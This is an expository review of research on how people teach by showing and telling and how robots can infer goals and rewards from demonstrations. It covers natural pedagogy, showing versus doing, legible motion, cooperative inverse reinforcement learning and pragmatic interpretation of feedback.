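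Children in both groups tried fewer kinds of action after the lesson than after the phone call. The Maya children averaged 4.2 after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call, and the American children averaged 2.9 and 5.5. Both groups also spent more of their time on the beeping part after the lesson. The researchers found no significant difference between the cultures in the size of either effect, although with so few children they could easily have missed one.

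This experiment had no baseline condition, so it can't show whether the lesson discouraged exploration or the phone call encouraged it. The children may also have paid less attention to the beep when the experimenter was ignoring them. The first concern is less serious because the earlier experiment with American two-year-olds included a baseline and found narrower play after a lesson.

After the lesson, the older Maya children spent 85% of their time on the beeping part and the younger ones 49%, while the American children showed no such trend with age. Maya adults talk to children more as the children get older, so the older ones may have learned what to expect from a lesson. However, only 17 Maya children received the lesson, and Shneidman and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

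Evidence from younger infants supports the sceptics more strongly. Shneidman, Gaskins and Woodward (2016), in *Child-directed teaching and social learning at 18 months of age*, taught Maya and American infants to use some objects on one day and let them watch people use other objects on another. The Maya infants imitated about equally in both cases. The American infants imitated more overall if the direct teaching came first. So at 18 months, ostensive signals don't appear to affect imitation the same way everywhere, even if children in both cultures distinguish lessons from other actions a year or so later.

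Teaching of this kind also occurs outside industrial societies. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* reports that even two- and three-year-olds in some of its recordings used natural pedagogy with infants. The paper suggests that teaching may become rare among hunter-gatherers after early childhood partly because it reduces children's exploration, and flexibility is useful in a mobile way of life. This explanation is speculative because it relies on laboratory experiments with toys to explain how societies raise their children.

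### A glance instead of a word

People can draw similar conclusions when the other person only looks or points. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, tested this with 231 American adults across six online experiments. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One table held an unfamiliar toy, and the other held an identical toy and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys, and participants had to choose which toy it wanted.

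If the animal had wanted the object that was on both tables, it could have made this clear by turning to the table with only that object. Turning to the other table therefore suggests that it wanted the object found only there. This inference has the same structure as the game with hats and glasses, and one round of the rational speech act model with α = 1 gives that object a probability of 3/4. In the first experiment, participants chose it between 77% and 81% of the time, whether the animal named the object, pointed or only looked.

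The inference disappeared when the animal couldn't have known about the alternative. When a barrier hid the table with one object, participants chose the different object 51% of the time, no better than guessing. They were also less likely to make the inference when the animal turned by accident. Participants were apparently considering what the animal knew and intended, not only where it was facing.

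Bohn and Frank believe that this reasoning is continuous with how young children use gaze and gesture to learn words, but these experiments don't test that directly. In their review, Bernard and colleagues report that children first show signs of expecting others to be informative at about two and a half, and use similar reasoning to learn words from about three. They report that this reasoning seems to be absent in infancy. If so, the ten-month-olds who kept searching in the wrong place were probably not thinking about what else the adult might have shown them. Eye contact must have affected them in some simpler way, either by directing their attention or by making them expect a lesson.

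## How does showing a task differ from doing it?

A person can also teach the robot through the way they carry the red cup. Someone who only wants to tidy up takes the easiest route to the shelf, but a teacher might choose one that makes the destination obvious sooner. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) describe this as the difference between doing a task and showing it. They modelled it by applying Shafto and colleagues' equations to whole sequences of actions.

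The model starts with a noisily optimal actor who is only doing the task. Multiplying the probabilities of this person's successive actions gives Do(*j* | *R*), the probability that they follow path *j* if the reward function is *R*. An observer who assumes that the person is only doing the task then applies Bayes' rule:

Obs(*R* | *j*) ∝ Do(*j* | *R*) P(*R*)

A demonstrator who is showing the task favours paths that would lead this observer to the right reward function:

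Show(*j* | *R*) ∝ Obs(*R* | *j*)^α

This is the pedagogical teacher's equation with paths instead of objects. The observer is a literal learner, who doesn't suspect that anyone is teaching.

### Two routes to the shelf

Suppose the floor is a grid three squares wide and two deep. The person stands in the middle of the near row, holding the red cup. The shelf is in the far left corner and the dishwasher in the far right, and the robot doesn't know where the cup is going. The person can reach the shelf in two steps, going either left then forward or forward then left.

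Suppose also that someone who is only doing the task takes a good step 90% of the time and makes a mistake 10% of the time, choosing evenly between equally good steps and evenly among possible mistakes. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the shelf and the dishwasher.

| Route to the shelf | Probability if the shelf is the goal | Probability if the dishwasher is the goal | Belief in the shelf after one step | Belief in the shelf after both steps |
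|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then forward | 0.405 | 0.010 | 82% | 97.6% |
| Forward, then left | 0.405 | 0.023 | 50% | 94.7% |

The two routes to the shelf are equally short, and someone heading there is equally likely to take either. Someone heading for the dishwasher would have to make two mistakes to go left first but only one to go forward first, because stepping forward is also a sensible way to start towards the dishwasher. The left-first route therefore leaves the robot with less than half as much uncertainty about where the person is going.

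Ho and colleagues proved that in a two-goal grid like this one, a demonstrator who is showing the task always prefers the outer route, though the preference can be very slight. With α at 1, the demonstrator goes left first 48.8% of the time and forward first 47.4% of the time, because either route ends at the shelf and so reveals the goal. Even with α at 20, the left-first share rises only to about 64%. When α is 1, the demonstrator also takes the cup to the dishwasher nearly 4% of the time. The equation accounts for what a path would make the robot believe, but not for whether the cup ends up in the right place.

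In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed the data from 59. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals and were told on each trial which one held the reward. People in the "do" group earned money for reaching that goal. People in the "show" group earned money according to how well a partner did at the task. The partner would see their moves but didn't know where the reward was.

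For two of the goals, the model favoured one direction of approach. People in the show group approached from that direction in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 in the do group (p < 0.001). The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people in the show group changed direction more than once on more trials (0.83 compared with 0.26, p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were swerving to signal that they were heading straight for the goal, but this is a guess they made after looking at the paths.

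The partner would see where each path ended, so a clearer route had little practical value. People chose it anyway, perhaps because onlookers in everyday life often need to know where someone is going before that person arrives.

### Safe and dangerous tiles

In the second experiment, people could teach an observer which tile colours were safe, which the destination alone couldn't reveal. The grid had a yellow goal, white tiles that were always safe, and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each of these three colours was either safe or lost the player two points when stepped on, so there were eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the show group also knew that an observer would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn the observer's points as well as their own. Ho and colleagues again recruited 60 people, and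 analysed data from 58.

A small calculation suggests that these demonstrators should go out of their way to step on safe colours. Suppose a person can cross either an orange tile or a white one, and the routes are otherwise equal. At a temperature of 1, someone who is only doing the task crosses the orange tile half the time if orange is safe and 12% of the time if it is dangerous. An observer with no prior opinion who sees the person cross the orange tile becomes 81% confident that orange is safe, and seeing them go back and cross it again raises that to 95%. If the person crosses the white tile, the observer becomes only 64% confident that orange is dangerous, because people often avoid a tile for no particular reason.

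| Average for each group | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy, higher when visits are spread more evenly) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Number of times people revisited a square | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the show group did all of this. The paper's test statistic for revisits is about half what the reported means and standard errors imply, but the difference between the groups is significant either way. The two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80), since detours over safe tiles lost them no points.

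Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. Although the algorithm assumes that the person is only doing the task, it recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were doing. The same was true of paths generated by the two models. A learner can therefore benefit from a good demonstration without knowing that it is a demonstration. However, the researchers had set the algorithm so that only the goal tile could be worth a positive number of points. This prevented it from wrongly inferring that a person who keeps returning to orange tiles is earning points there.

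### Planning for what the observer will believe

A demonstrator who cared only about the observer's beliefs would cross any number of dangerous tiles to make a point. The 2016 model also needs a list of complete paths, with a limit on their length, before it can choose among them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, removed both limitations by treating the observer's beliefs as part of the state of the world. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, developed the idea further. In their version, the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, when the observer has beliefs *b*, is:

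Q(*a*, *s*, *b*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + β (*b*′(*w*) − *b*(*w*)) + γ max Q(*a*′, *s*′, *b*′)]

The sum runs over the states *s*′ that might follow. The first term in the square brackets is the ordinary reward for the action, including any penalty. In the second term, *w* is the truth that the demonstrator wants to convey, and *b*(*w*) and *b*′(*w*) are the observer's confidence in it before and after seeing the action. The weight β controls how much the demonstrator cares about informing the observer, and if it is zero, the demonstrator is only doing the task. The last term is the discounted value of acting as well as possible from then on.

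In their simulations of the tile game, Ho and colleagues set β to 10. Without discounting, a demonstrator who would lose two points on a dangerous tile should step on it only if that raised the observer's confidence in the right reward function by more than 20 percentage points. In the six-square grid, the left-first route leaves the robot about 2.9 percentage points more confident than the forward-first route, so it is worth only 0.29 points of extra effort. Discounting makes the left-first route more attractive because it informs the robot a step earlier.

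The later model also explains why someone would return to a square and do something different there. A planner who considers only the grid has no reason to choose differently on the second visit, but a demonstrator who keeps track of the observer might, because the observer has learned something since the first. The demonstrator can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. In the orange-tile calculation, the first crossing raises the observer's confidence by 31 percentage points, the second by 14 and the third by 4. If a crossing is worthwhile only when it raises confidence by more than 10 points, the demonstrator should cross twice and move on.

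Ho and colleagues fitted this model to the paths from the original tile experiment. It fitted better than ordinary planning on seven of the eight reward functions when people were showing the task, and on one of the eight when they were doing it. The 2020 paper fitted the model to each person separately, with much the same result. Both analyses used the same 58 people as the 2016 paper, so they describe the original finding better but don't independently replicate it.

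### Taking a risk to make a point

The 2020 paper also includes a new game, which the older model couldn't handle because the same action could have different results. People crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points. Each step cost one point, and landing on a red tile cost ten. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile, which happened three-quarters of the time with strong jumpers and a quarter of the time with weak ones. All 80 participants knew whether their jumpers were strong or weak, and the 41 in the show group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner guessed which correctly.

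A demonstrator could jump repeatedly over harmless tiles and let the partner count the successes. They could also jump towards a red tile, which loses an average of 2.5 points with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so taking the risk suggests that the player expects the jump to work. Suppose people with strong jumpers take such risks eight times as often as people with weak ones. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the jumper is strong, then sees somebody try the risky jump and fail, should become 73% sure. The failure alone would have lowered that probability to 25%.

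People in the show group jumped more often, and more of their jumps were risky. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, demonstrators took extra risks when they expected the observer to think about why somebody would jump, but had no reason to if they expected the observer to learn only from the results of jumps. This is stronger evidence than the tile game that people plan around an observer's reasoning, because people in the tile game could have visited more safe colours by following a rule such as "show them everything".

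### Does it help to know that someone is showing?

Good demonstrations help people as well as algorithms. In the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed all 464 paths from the tile experiment to new participants, each of whom watched one path and judged whether each colour was safe. The researchers told some participants that the player knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours. They did not tell the others this. Both groups included people who saw a path made to show the task and people who saw a path made just to do it.

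Paths from people who were showing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. Knowing that the player was trying to teach multiplied them by 1.14, an effect that only just reached significance. Someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the first effect and 77% with the second. Although knowing that the player was teaching improved accuracy much less, it raised people's confidence about as much as the better paths did, by between three and four points on a scale from 0 to 100.

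Among 320 observers of the jumper game, the odds of answering correctly were more than twice as high after watching someone show the task as after watching someone simply do it. Telling observers that the player was trying to teach had no effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that this was because only two answers were possible, which left little to infer. In these experiments, most of the benefit of showing came from the demonstrator's choices. Knowing why the demonstrator made those choices gave observers a small, unreliable additional benefit.

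### Robots that make their intentions clear

Roboticists have studied the same problem with the roles reversed, so that a robot moves and a person watches. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion, which people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the motion.

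Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand side by side, and a robot arm reaches for the red one on the left. The most predictable movement is a direct reach, but for much of the way it would look almost the same as a reach for the blue cup. Swinging the arm out to the left is more legible but less predictable. Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, designed an algorithm that exaggerates a robot's movements but limits how far they may depart from what an observer would expect. In tests with people new to the robot, exaggeration within the limit made the robot's goal clearer. Movements beyond the limit confused people and made them less confident that they knew its goal.

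An ideal Bayesian observer with a fixed list of goals wouldn't get confused like this. If a flourish is equally unlikely under every goal on the list, it cancels out of Bayes' rule, however odd it looks. People presumably wonder whether the robot has some other goal or has broken down. A demonstrator who plans for an ideal observer may therefore exaggerate more than a real person can follow.

### When words work better

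Teachers can often say what they mean instead of showing it. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared telling with showing in a game for pairs. The learner moved around a screen collecting shapes, some of which added a point while others took one away. The teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner a message or played the round again while the learner watched. The rule for the values could be as simple as "blue is good", or it could combine colour, shape and whether the object was solid or hollow.

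Among the 208 pairs who finished the first experiment, learners whose teachers used words understood the rule better than those who watched demonstrations, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045). A teacher using words can state a rule such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", but a learner watching a demonstration has to infer it from the objects the teacher collects.

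The second experiment, which 284 pairs finished, hid the colours and shapes from some of the teachers, who could still see where the valuable objects were. Their messages were much less useful, but their demonstrations worked about as well as before. Even with the simplest rules, pairs who relied on messages from these teachers scored worse than pairs who used demonstrations. Similarly, a colour-blind person who remembers which objects belong on the shelf could put them there one at a time, but couldn't tell the robot that they are all red.

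*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) makes the difference easy to see because its earlier version of the game included people who played without a teacher.

| Who taught the learner | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 59 |
| Teacher sending messages, could see colours and shapes | 100 |
| Teacher sending messages, could see only values | 59 |
| Teacher demonstrating, could see colours and shapes | 98 |
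| Teacher demonstrating, could see only values | 105 |

Messages from teachers who couldn't see what the learner saw were no better than no teaching at all.

The demonstrators in these games mostly weren't showing the task in Ho and colleagues' sense. In the second 2023 experiment, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round, which is what someone only doing the task would aim for. In the 2020 game, the teachers' own points didn't count, so they could have picked up a bad object to teach the observer something, but the researchers found no sign of this. One possible reason is that players had only eight seconds, which left little time for detours. Playing well also revealed a lot, because a good player collected several valuable objects and avoided the others. In the tile game, by contrast, the fastest route could miss a safe colour. People may change how they do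 a task mainly when doing it normally would leave out something the observer needs.

### How can an observer tell?

To benefit from a teacher's choices, a learner first has to notice that somebody is teaching. The model can represent an observer who is unsure of this and uses each action to judge both what is true and whether the demonstrator means to convey it. When Ho and colleagues gave such an observer the paths from their two games, it rated deliberate teaching as more probable if the person really had been showing. Inefficiency is a useful clue. Walking back and forth over an orange tile is hard to explain as an attempt to reach the goal, whereas the left-first route to the shelf is as quick as the alternative and so gives little evidence about whether the person is teaching.

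But inefficiency alone isn't enough to make a movement seem communicative. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 students one-second videos of a woman making everyday movements, such as twisting a puzzle cube. She made the same movement with the object in her hand, with it on the table within reach, or with no object in sight. The students rated how communicative each video was from 1 to 7 and described what the woman was doing.

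| Where the object was | Average rating | Descriptions that identified the action |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| On the table | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

Videos with the object on the table scored higher than those with no object, so the lack of a practical effect doesn't fully explain why people see an action as communicative. The movements seemed most communicative when viewers could recognise their usual purpose and see that they weren't achieving it. When the object was on the table or absent, the actions that more viewers recognised also got higher ratings. But these were mimes, and a person teaching a task usually has the object in their hand. Viewers of a real demonstration would need some other clue, such as slow or repeated movements, or a teacher who speaks to them.

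A learner who misses the clues can mistake the teaching for part of the task. Ho and colleagues give the example of a parent who folds shoelaces to look like bunny ears. A child who doesn't realise that the bunny ears are for their benefit can only assume that making them helps to tie the shoe.

Ho and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem because a coloured tile in the tile game can only be safe or dangerous. Suppose a literal learner also thought that orange might be worth two points, and considered all three possibilities equally likely. After seeing the person choose the orange tile once, the learner would give "worth points" a probability of 59%. After a second crossing, this would rise to 75%, and the probability of the right answer, "safe but worth nothing", would fall from 33% to 24%. Repeating the crossing would therefore mislead this learner, although it helps one who considers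 only two possibilities.

A learner can recognise that somebody is teaching without always knowing which parts of the demonstration matter. In a 2013 version of the experiment in which an adult turns on a lamp with their head, Király, Csibra and Gergely varied whether the adult's hands were free or holding a blanket. Infants whom the adult had addressed copied the head movement more often if the hands had been free, but the researchers found no such difference among the other infants. The model in Ho and colleagues' 2020 paper reproduces this pattern, although they built the simulation after the results were known. A teacher with free hands could have used them, so choosing the head suggests that the head matters.

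The same inference could mislead the robot. Suppose the person could slide the red cup straight onto the shelf, but lifts it high first. A robot that knows it is watching a lesson might conclude that cups must go up before they go on the shelf. To avoid this mistake, it would have to consider what else the person might have meant to show by lifting the cup, such as its colour.

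## How can a machine infer a reward from the way a person chose to show it?

A person who shows a robot where the red cup goes usually wants the other objects to end up in the right place, and informing the robot is worth some effort only because it helps with that. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this situation as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the reward function.

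"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" raises two objections to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the person's reward function would want coffee for itself. The paper instead defines a game in which the robot's goal is always to get the human what the human wants. Second, an expert who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because an efficient demonstration never shows where the spare supplies are or what to do when something goes wrong.

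### The parts of the game

The game is a Markov decision process with two players. Each player has a set of actions, and the next state and the reward depend on what both of them do. The reward also depends on a parameter, θ, which has a known set of possible values. The game includes a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ. In the red cup example, the state is what is on the shelf, and θ represents whether the person wants "red things", "cups" or "red cups".

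At the start, the human learns θ and the robot doesn't, though both know how probable each value was beforehand. At every step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Neither player is rewarded for teaching or learning itself, so these are worthwhile only if they lead to more reward later.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner controlling both players could find the best pair of strategies. The planner's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which part of the state is hidden, in this case θ. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. However, this approach relies on the human and the robot agreeing on their strategies before the game begins, which isn't realistic for a person and a newly delivered robot.

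### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why a human who simply acts optimally may not be giving the robot the best response. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

An expert who ignored the robot would make two paperclips if θ were above 1/2 and two staples if it were below. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two staples by making 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that the human values them equally and makes 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

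| Human makes | Value of the human's items | Robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. This choice gives a higher total reward whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that knew the human was doing this would still respond in the same way, so neither player would have a reason to change.

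Averaged across all values of θ, teaching raises the expected total in this example only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people have a clear enough preference that two identical items already lead the robot to the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove only that expert behaviour isn't the best response in some games, not how much worse it is.

A larger experiment then compared the two kinds of demonstration. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. The reward depended on either three or ten features, each centred on a different part of the map. The robot used a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed the human wasn't teaching. The expert human maximised the reward collected during the demonstration, while the instructive human also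 tried to match the mixture of features that the algorithm would expect under the true reward function.

In one example with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive human visited both areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot inferred the reward more accurately and lost less reward when it learned from instructive demonstrations rather than expert ones. It learned best from instructive demonstrations when it expected the human to be moderately noisy. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions led to the same path for it to tell them apart.

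These results agree with Ho and colleagues' finding that a literal algorithm learned more from people who were showing a task. But here a program designed to suit the robot's algorithm stood in for the human, so the experiment shows what good teaching could achieve, not whether people would teach that way.

### Soup or salad

The robot in the grid was a literal learner. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) worked out what should happen when the robot also knows that the human is taking its beliefs into account. They combined the game with Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching and assumed that the human can make mistakes.

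In their version, the human sees the robot's action *m* before choosing an action *a*. Write *s* for the state and *b* for the robot's beliefs. The human is more likely to choose actions that lead to better results for the team:

H(*a* | *s*, *b*, *m*, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(*s*, *b*, *a*, *m*, θ))

Here β is the inverse of the temperature, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. Q is the total reward the team can expect, including what the robot will do after learning from *a*. The robot treats the human's choice as evidence:

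*b*′(θ) ∝ H(*a* | *s*, *b*, *m*, θ) *b*(θ)

The robot then takes the action with the highest expected Q given its new beliefs. As in the teaching model, the equations depend on each other, because the value of the person's action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on how valuable the action would be under each θ. Fisac and colleagues solve the equations by working backwards from the last step of the task, finding a fixed point at each step.

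Their example is a kitchen where the human wants either soup or salad and can't tell the robot which. Both dishes need toasted bread. Soup also needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. Both the human and the robot can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad.

On the second turn, the human waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Someone who wanted salad might then leave the spinach to the robot, so waiting is only weak evidence against salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to show it.

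For example, suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants soup, and someone who wants soup always waits. If the robot's model predicts that someone who wants salad would wait half the time, seeing the person wait raises the probability of soup to 33%. If the model predicts that they would wait only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 83%. In Fisac and colleagues' example, the human takes the same actions in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot makes soup.

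They also simulated a version with four recipes, in which the robot initially considered each recipe equally likely.

| Simulated human | Correct recipe, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Correct recipe, pragmatic-pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Slightly noisy (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

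The comparison changes both players at once, because the human teaches only in the pragmatic-pedagogic version. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the robot's interpretation. The robot also had an accurate model of the human throughout, and no real people took part.

### Faster planning and a small human trial

Solving these games is slow because a planner that controls both players has to consider what the human would do under every possible θ. With three ingredients and the option of waiting, each player has four actions. If there are four recipes, the human has 4^4, or 256, ways to assign an action to each recipe. Combining these with the robot's four actions gives the planner 1,024 options at each step.

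Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to consider only the robot's four actions. The human already knows θ, so once the planner has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate the value of each human action directly instead of searching through all 256 rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, this reduced the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

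The method requires the human's choices to depend on the long-run value of each action, including how the robot will respond, and the planner must know how the choices depend on that value. The human doesn't have to be perfectly rational, but someone who always put cups away first out of habit would violate this assumption unless the model included the habit.

Once they could solve larger games, Malik and colleagues could examine the strategies that emerged. In one game, a human who wanted soup prepared tomatoes, and one who wanted a sandwich did nothing. Waiting wasted a turn, but the robot could infer from it that the human didn't want soup. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, waiting meant the opposite. What a robot can infer from waiting depends on what the person could have done instead.

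In further simulations, the human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's assumptions. Averaged over four kinds of robot, the pair prepared the right recipe 94% of the time when a rational human taught the robot and 70% of the time when a rational human ignored the robot's need to learn. For noisy humans, the figures were 91% and 41%.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of them men and all between 18 and 25. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, a "pragmatic" one designed to expect teaching and one that wasn't. The pragmatic robot's overall advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, but each person tried that version only once with each robot.

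Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot. But the researchers had described it as a "student" and the other robot as an "observer", which may have influenced people's behaviour and ratings. The paper's appendix calls the results strong evidence, but its main text more reasonably calls the study very preliminary. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, which suggests that people may teach even a robot that isn't designed to expect teaching.

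*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a much smaller game, in which a human and a robot each place one block to complete a shape. The human's move can raise a literal robot's belief in the right shape by only a limited amount. For instance, if a move is the only correct one for the first shape and one of two correct moves for the second, seeing a rational human make it doubles the odds of the first. A robot whose initial belief in the first shape was below 1/3 would still favour the second. A pragmatic robot can raise its belief in the first shape more, because a human who wanted the second could have made the move that fits only that one. The paper proves that the pragmatic robot completes the right shape even from a starting belief below 1/3, as long as the human is almost perfectly rational. This is a mathematical result about an idealised human, so it doesn't add to the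 evidence from the pilot.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

People can also correct a robot, praise it, give it orders or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed learning from all of these in the same way, by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A grounding function connects each option to something the robot could do, because a reward function can score a robot's behaviour but not a sentence or the press of a button.

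| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two paths | That path |
| Demonstration | Any possible path | That path |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there or continuing as planned |
| Praise or punishment | Either one | The robot's path or the path the person expected |
| Instruction | Any relevant sentence | All paths that fit the sentence, with equal probability |
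| State of the room | Any state the person could have left | All past behaviour that would have led to that state |

If *C* is the set of options and ψ(*c*) is the behaviour that option *c* stands for, the probability of choosing *c* under reward function *R* is:

P(*c* | *R*, *C*) ∝ exp(β *R*(ψ(*c*)))

When an option stands for several possible behaviours, their average reward replaces *R*(ψ(*c*)). The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about *R*. The formula is the usual model of a noisily optimal actor, applied to a wider range of choices.

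Some of these choices are easy to overlook. If someone switches off a robot that is about to cross a carpet, the robot can infer that standing still was better than crossing. If the robot finds the carpet spotless in a busy house, it can infer that people have been avoiding it, even though nobody meant to teach the robot anything. Jeon and colleagues note that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech act model.

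A robot can also learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. In one simulation, a robot was heading for lava, and the human could correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction also went through lava, the human switched it off. A robot that considered the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch. In other simulations, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons were better for settling the details later. All the humans in these experiments were simulated, and they chose their feedback using the same formula the robot used to interpret it.

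### The photographs the person could have taken

Jeon and colleagues didn't apply their method to goal examples, but a person who photographs a finished shelf also chooses what to show. Suppose the person sends a picture of the red cup on the shelf with the lamp on. They could have photographed any of the four objects, with the lamp on or off, so there were eight possible pictures. The robot considers "red things", "cups" and "red cups", each with the lamp either required to be on or irrelevant. These six rules start out equally likely, so the probability that colour matters is 2/3 and the probability that the lamp matters is 1/2.

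The simplest grounding treats the photograph as the shelf it shows, with a reward of 1 if the person would accept that shelf and 0 otherwise. If β is very high, the person is equally likely to take any acceptable picture. Someone who wants red things and doesn't care about the lamp has four acceptable pictures, so they take this one a quarter of the time. If the lamp has to be on, they have two. Someone who wants red cups has two if the lamp doesn't matter and one if it does. Bayes' rule raises the probability that colour matters to 3/4 and the probability that the lamp matters to 2/3, as strong sampling does.

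But a person who sends a photograph usually wants to tell the robot something. The robot can allow for this by scoring each picture by the probability a literal robot would give the right rule after seeing it. This is a slight change to Jeon and colleagues' formula, which scores behaviour. If the score is the logarithm of that probability and β = 1, this gives the pedagogical teacher's rule with α = 1. The table compares the two readings for different sets of possible pictures. In every case, the probability that the object must be a cup is the same as the probability that colour matters.

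| Pictures the person could have taken | Colour matters, literal reading | Lamp matters, literal reading | Colour matters, pragmatic reading | Lamp matters, pragmatic reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object, lamp on or off | 3/4 | 2/3 | 6/7 | 4/5 |
| Any object, lamp always on | 3/4 | 1/2 | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Red cup only, lamp on or off | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

In the first row, the pragmatic robot becomes more confident that the lamp matters, because someone who didn't care about it could have turned it off to show that. In the second row, it was too dark to take a picture without the lamp, so the robot learns nothing about the lamp, even though it is on in the picture. It still learns as much about colour. In the third row, the other objects are in the dishwasher, so the robot learns nothing new about colour from the picture.

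To interpret a photograph, the robot therefore needs to know what the person could have changed. The picture doesn't show this, and a robot that gets it wrong may become confident that a chance detail reflects what the person wants. It may be worth asking the person whether they could have turned the lamp off.

### Instructions and descriptions

A person can also give a robot an instruction, such as "put the red cup on the shelf", which tells it what to do now, or a description, such as "red things belong on the shelf", which tells it something about the reward function. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) used the rational speech act model to work out when a helpful speaker would choose each.

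Their example is a guide advising tourists who are picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features, so a spotted blue mushroom gains a point for its spots and loses two for being blue. The guide can name a mushroom to pick or state the value of one feature. In the standard model, speakers try to be informative, but here they try to increase the listener's reward:

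U = (1/*H*) U(present) + (1 − 1/*H*) U(future)

The horizon *H* is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the message. U(present) is the expected reward in the patch that the guide and listener can both see, and U(future) is the average reward in patches that the guide can't see. If *H* is 1, only the present patch matters, and an instruction works best. As *H* grows, descriptions become more useful because they also apply to mushrooms in the unseen patches. In one simulation, the guide recommended a spotted red mushroom when the horizon was short, but described the value of green when it was long enough, even though no mushroom in the current patch was green.

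A pragmatic listener infers the reward function from the speaker's choice of what to say. If the listener doesn't know the speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead the speaker was thinking, it can infer that too. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the present patch, so the listener shouldn't generalise far from it, while a description suggests that the speaker had later choices in mind.

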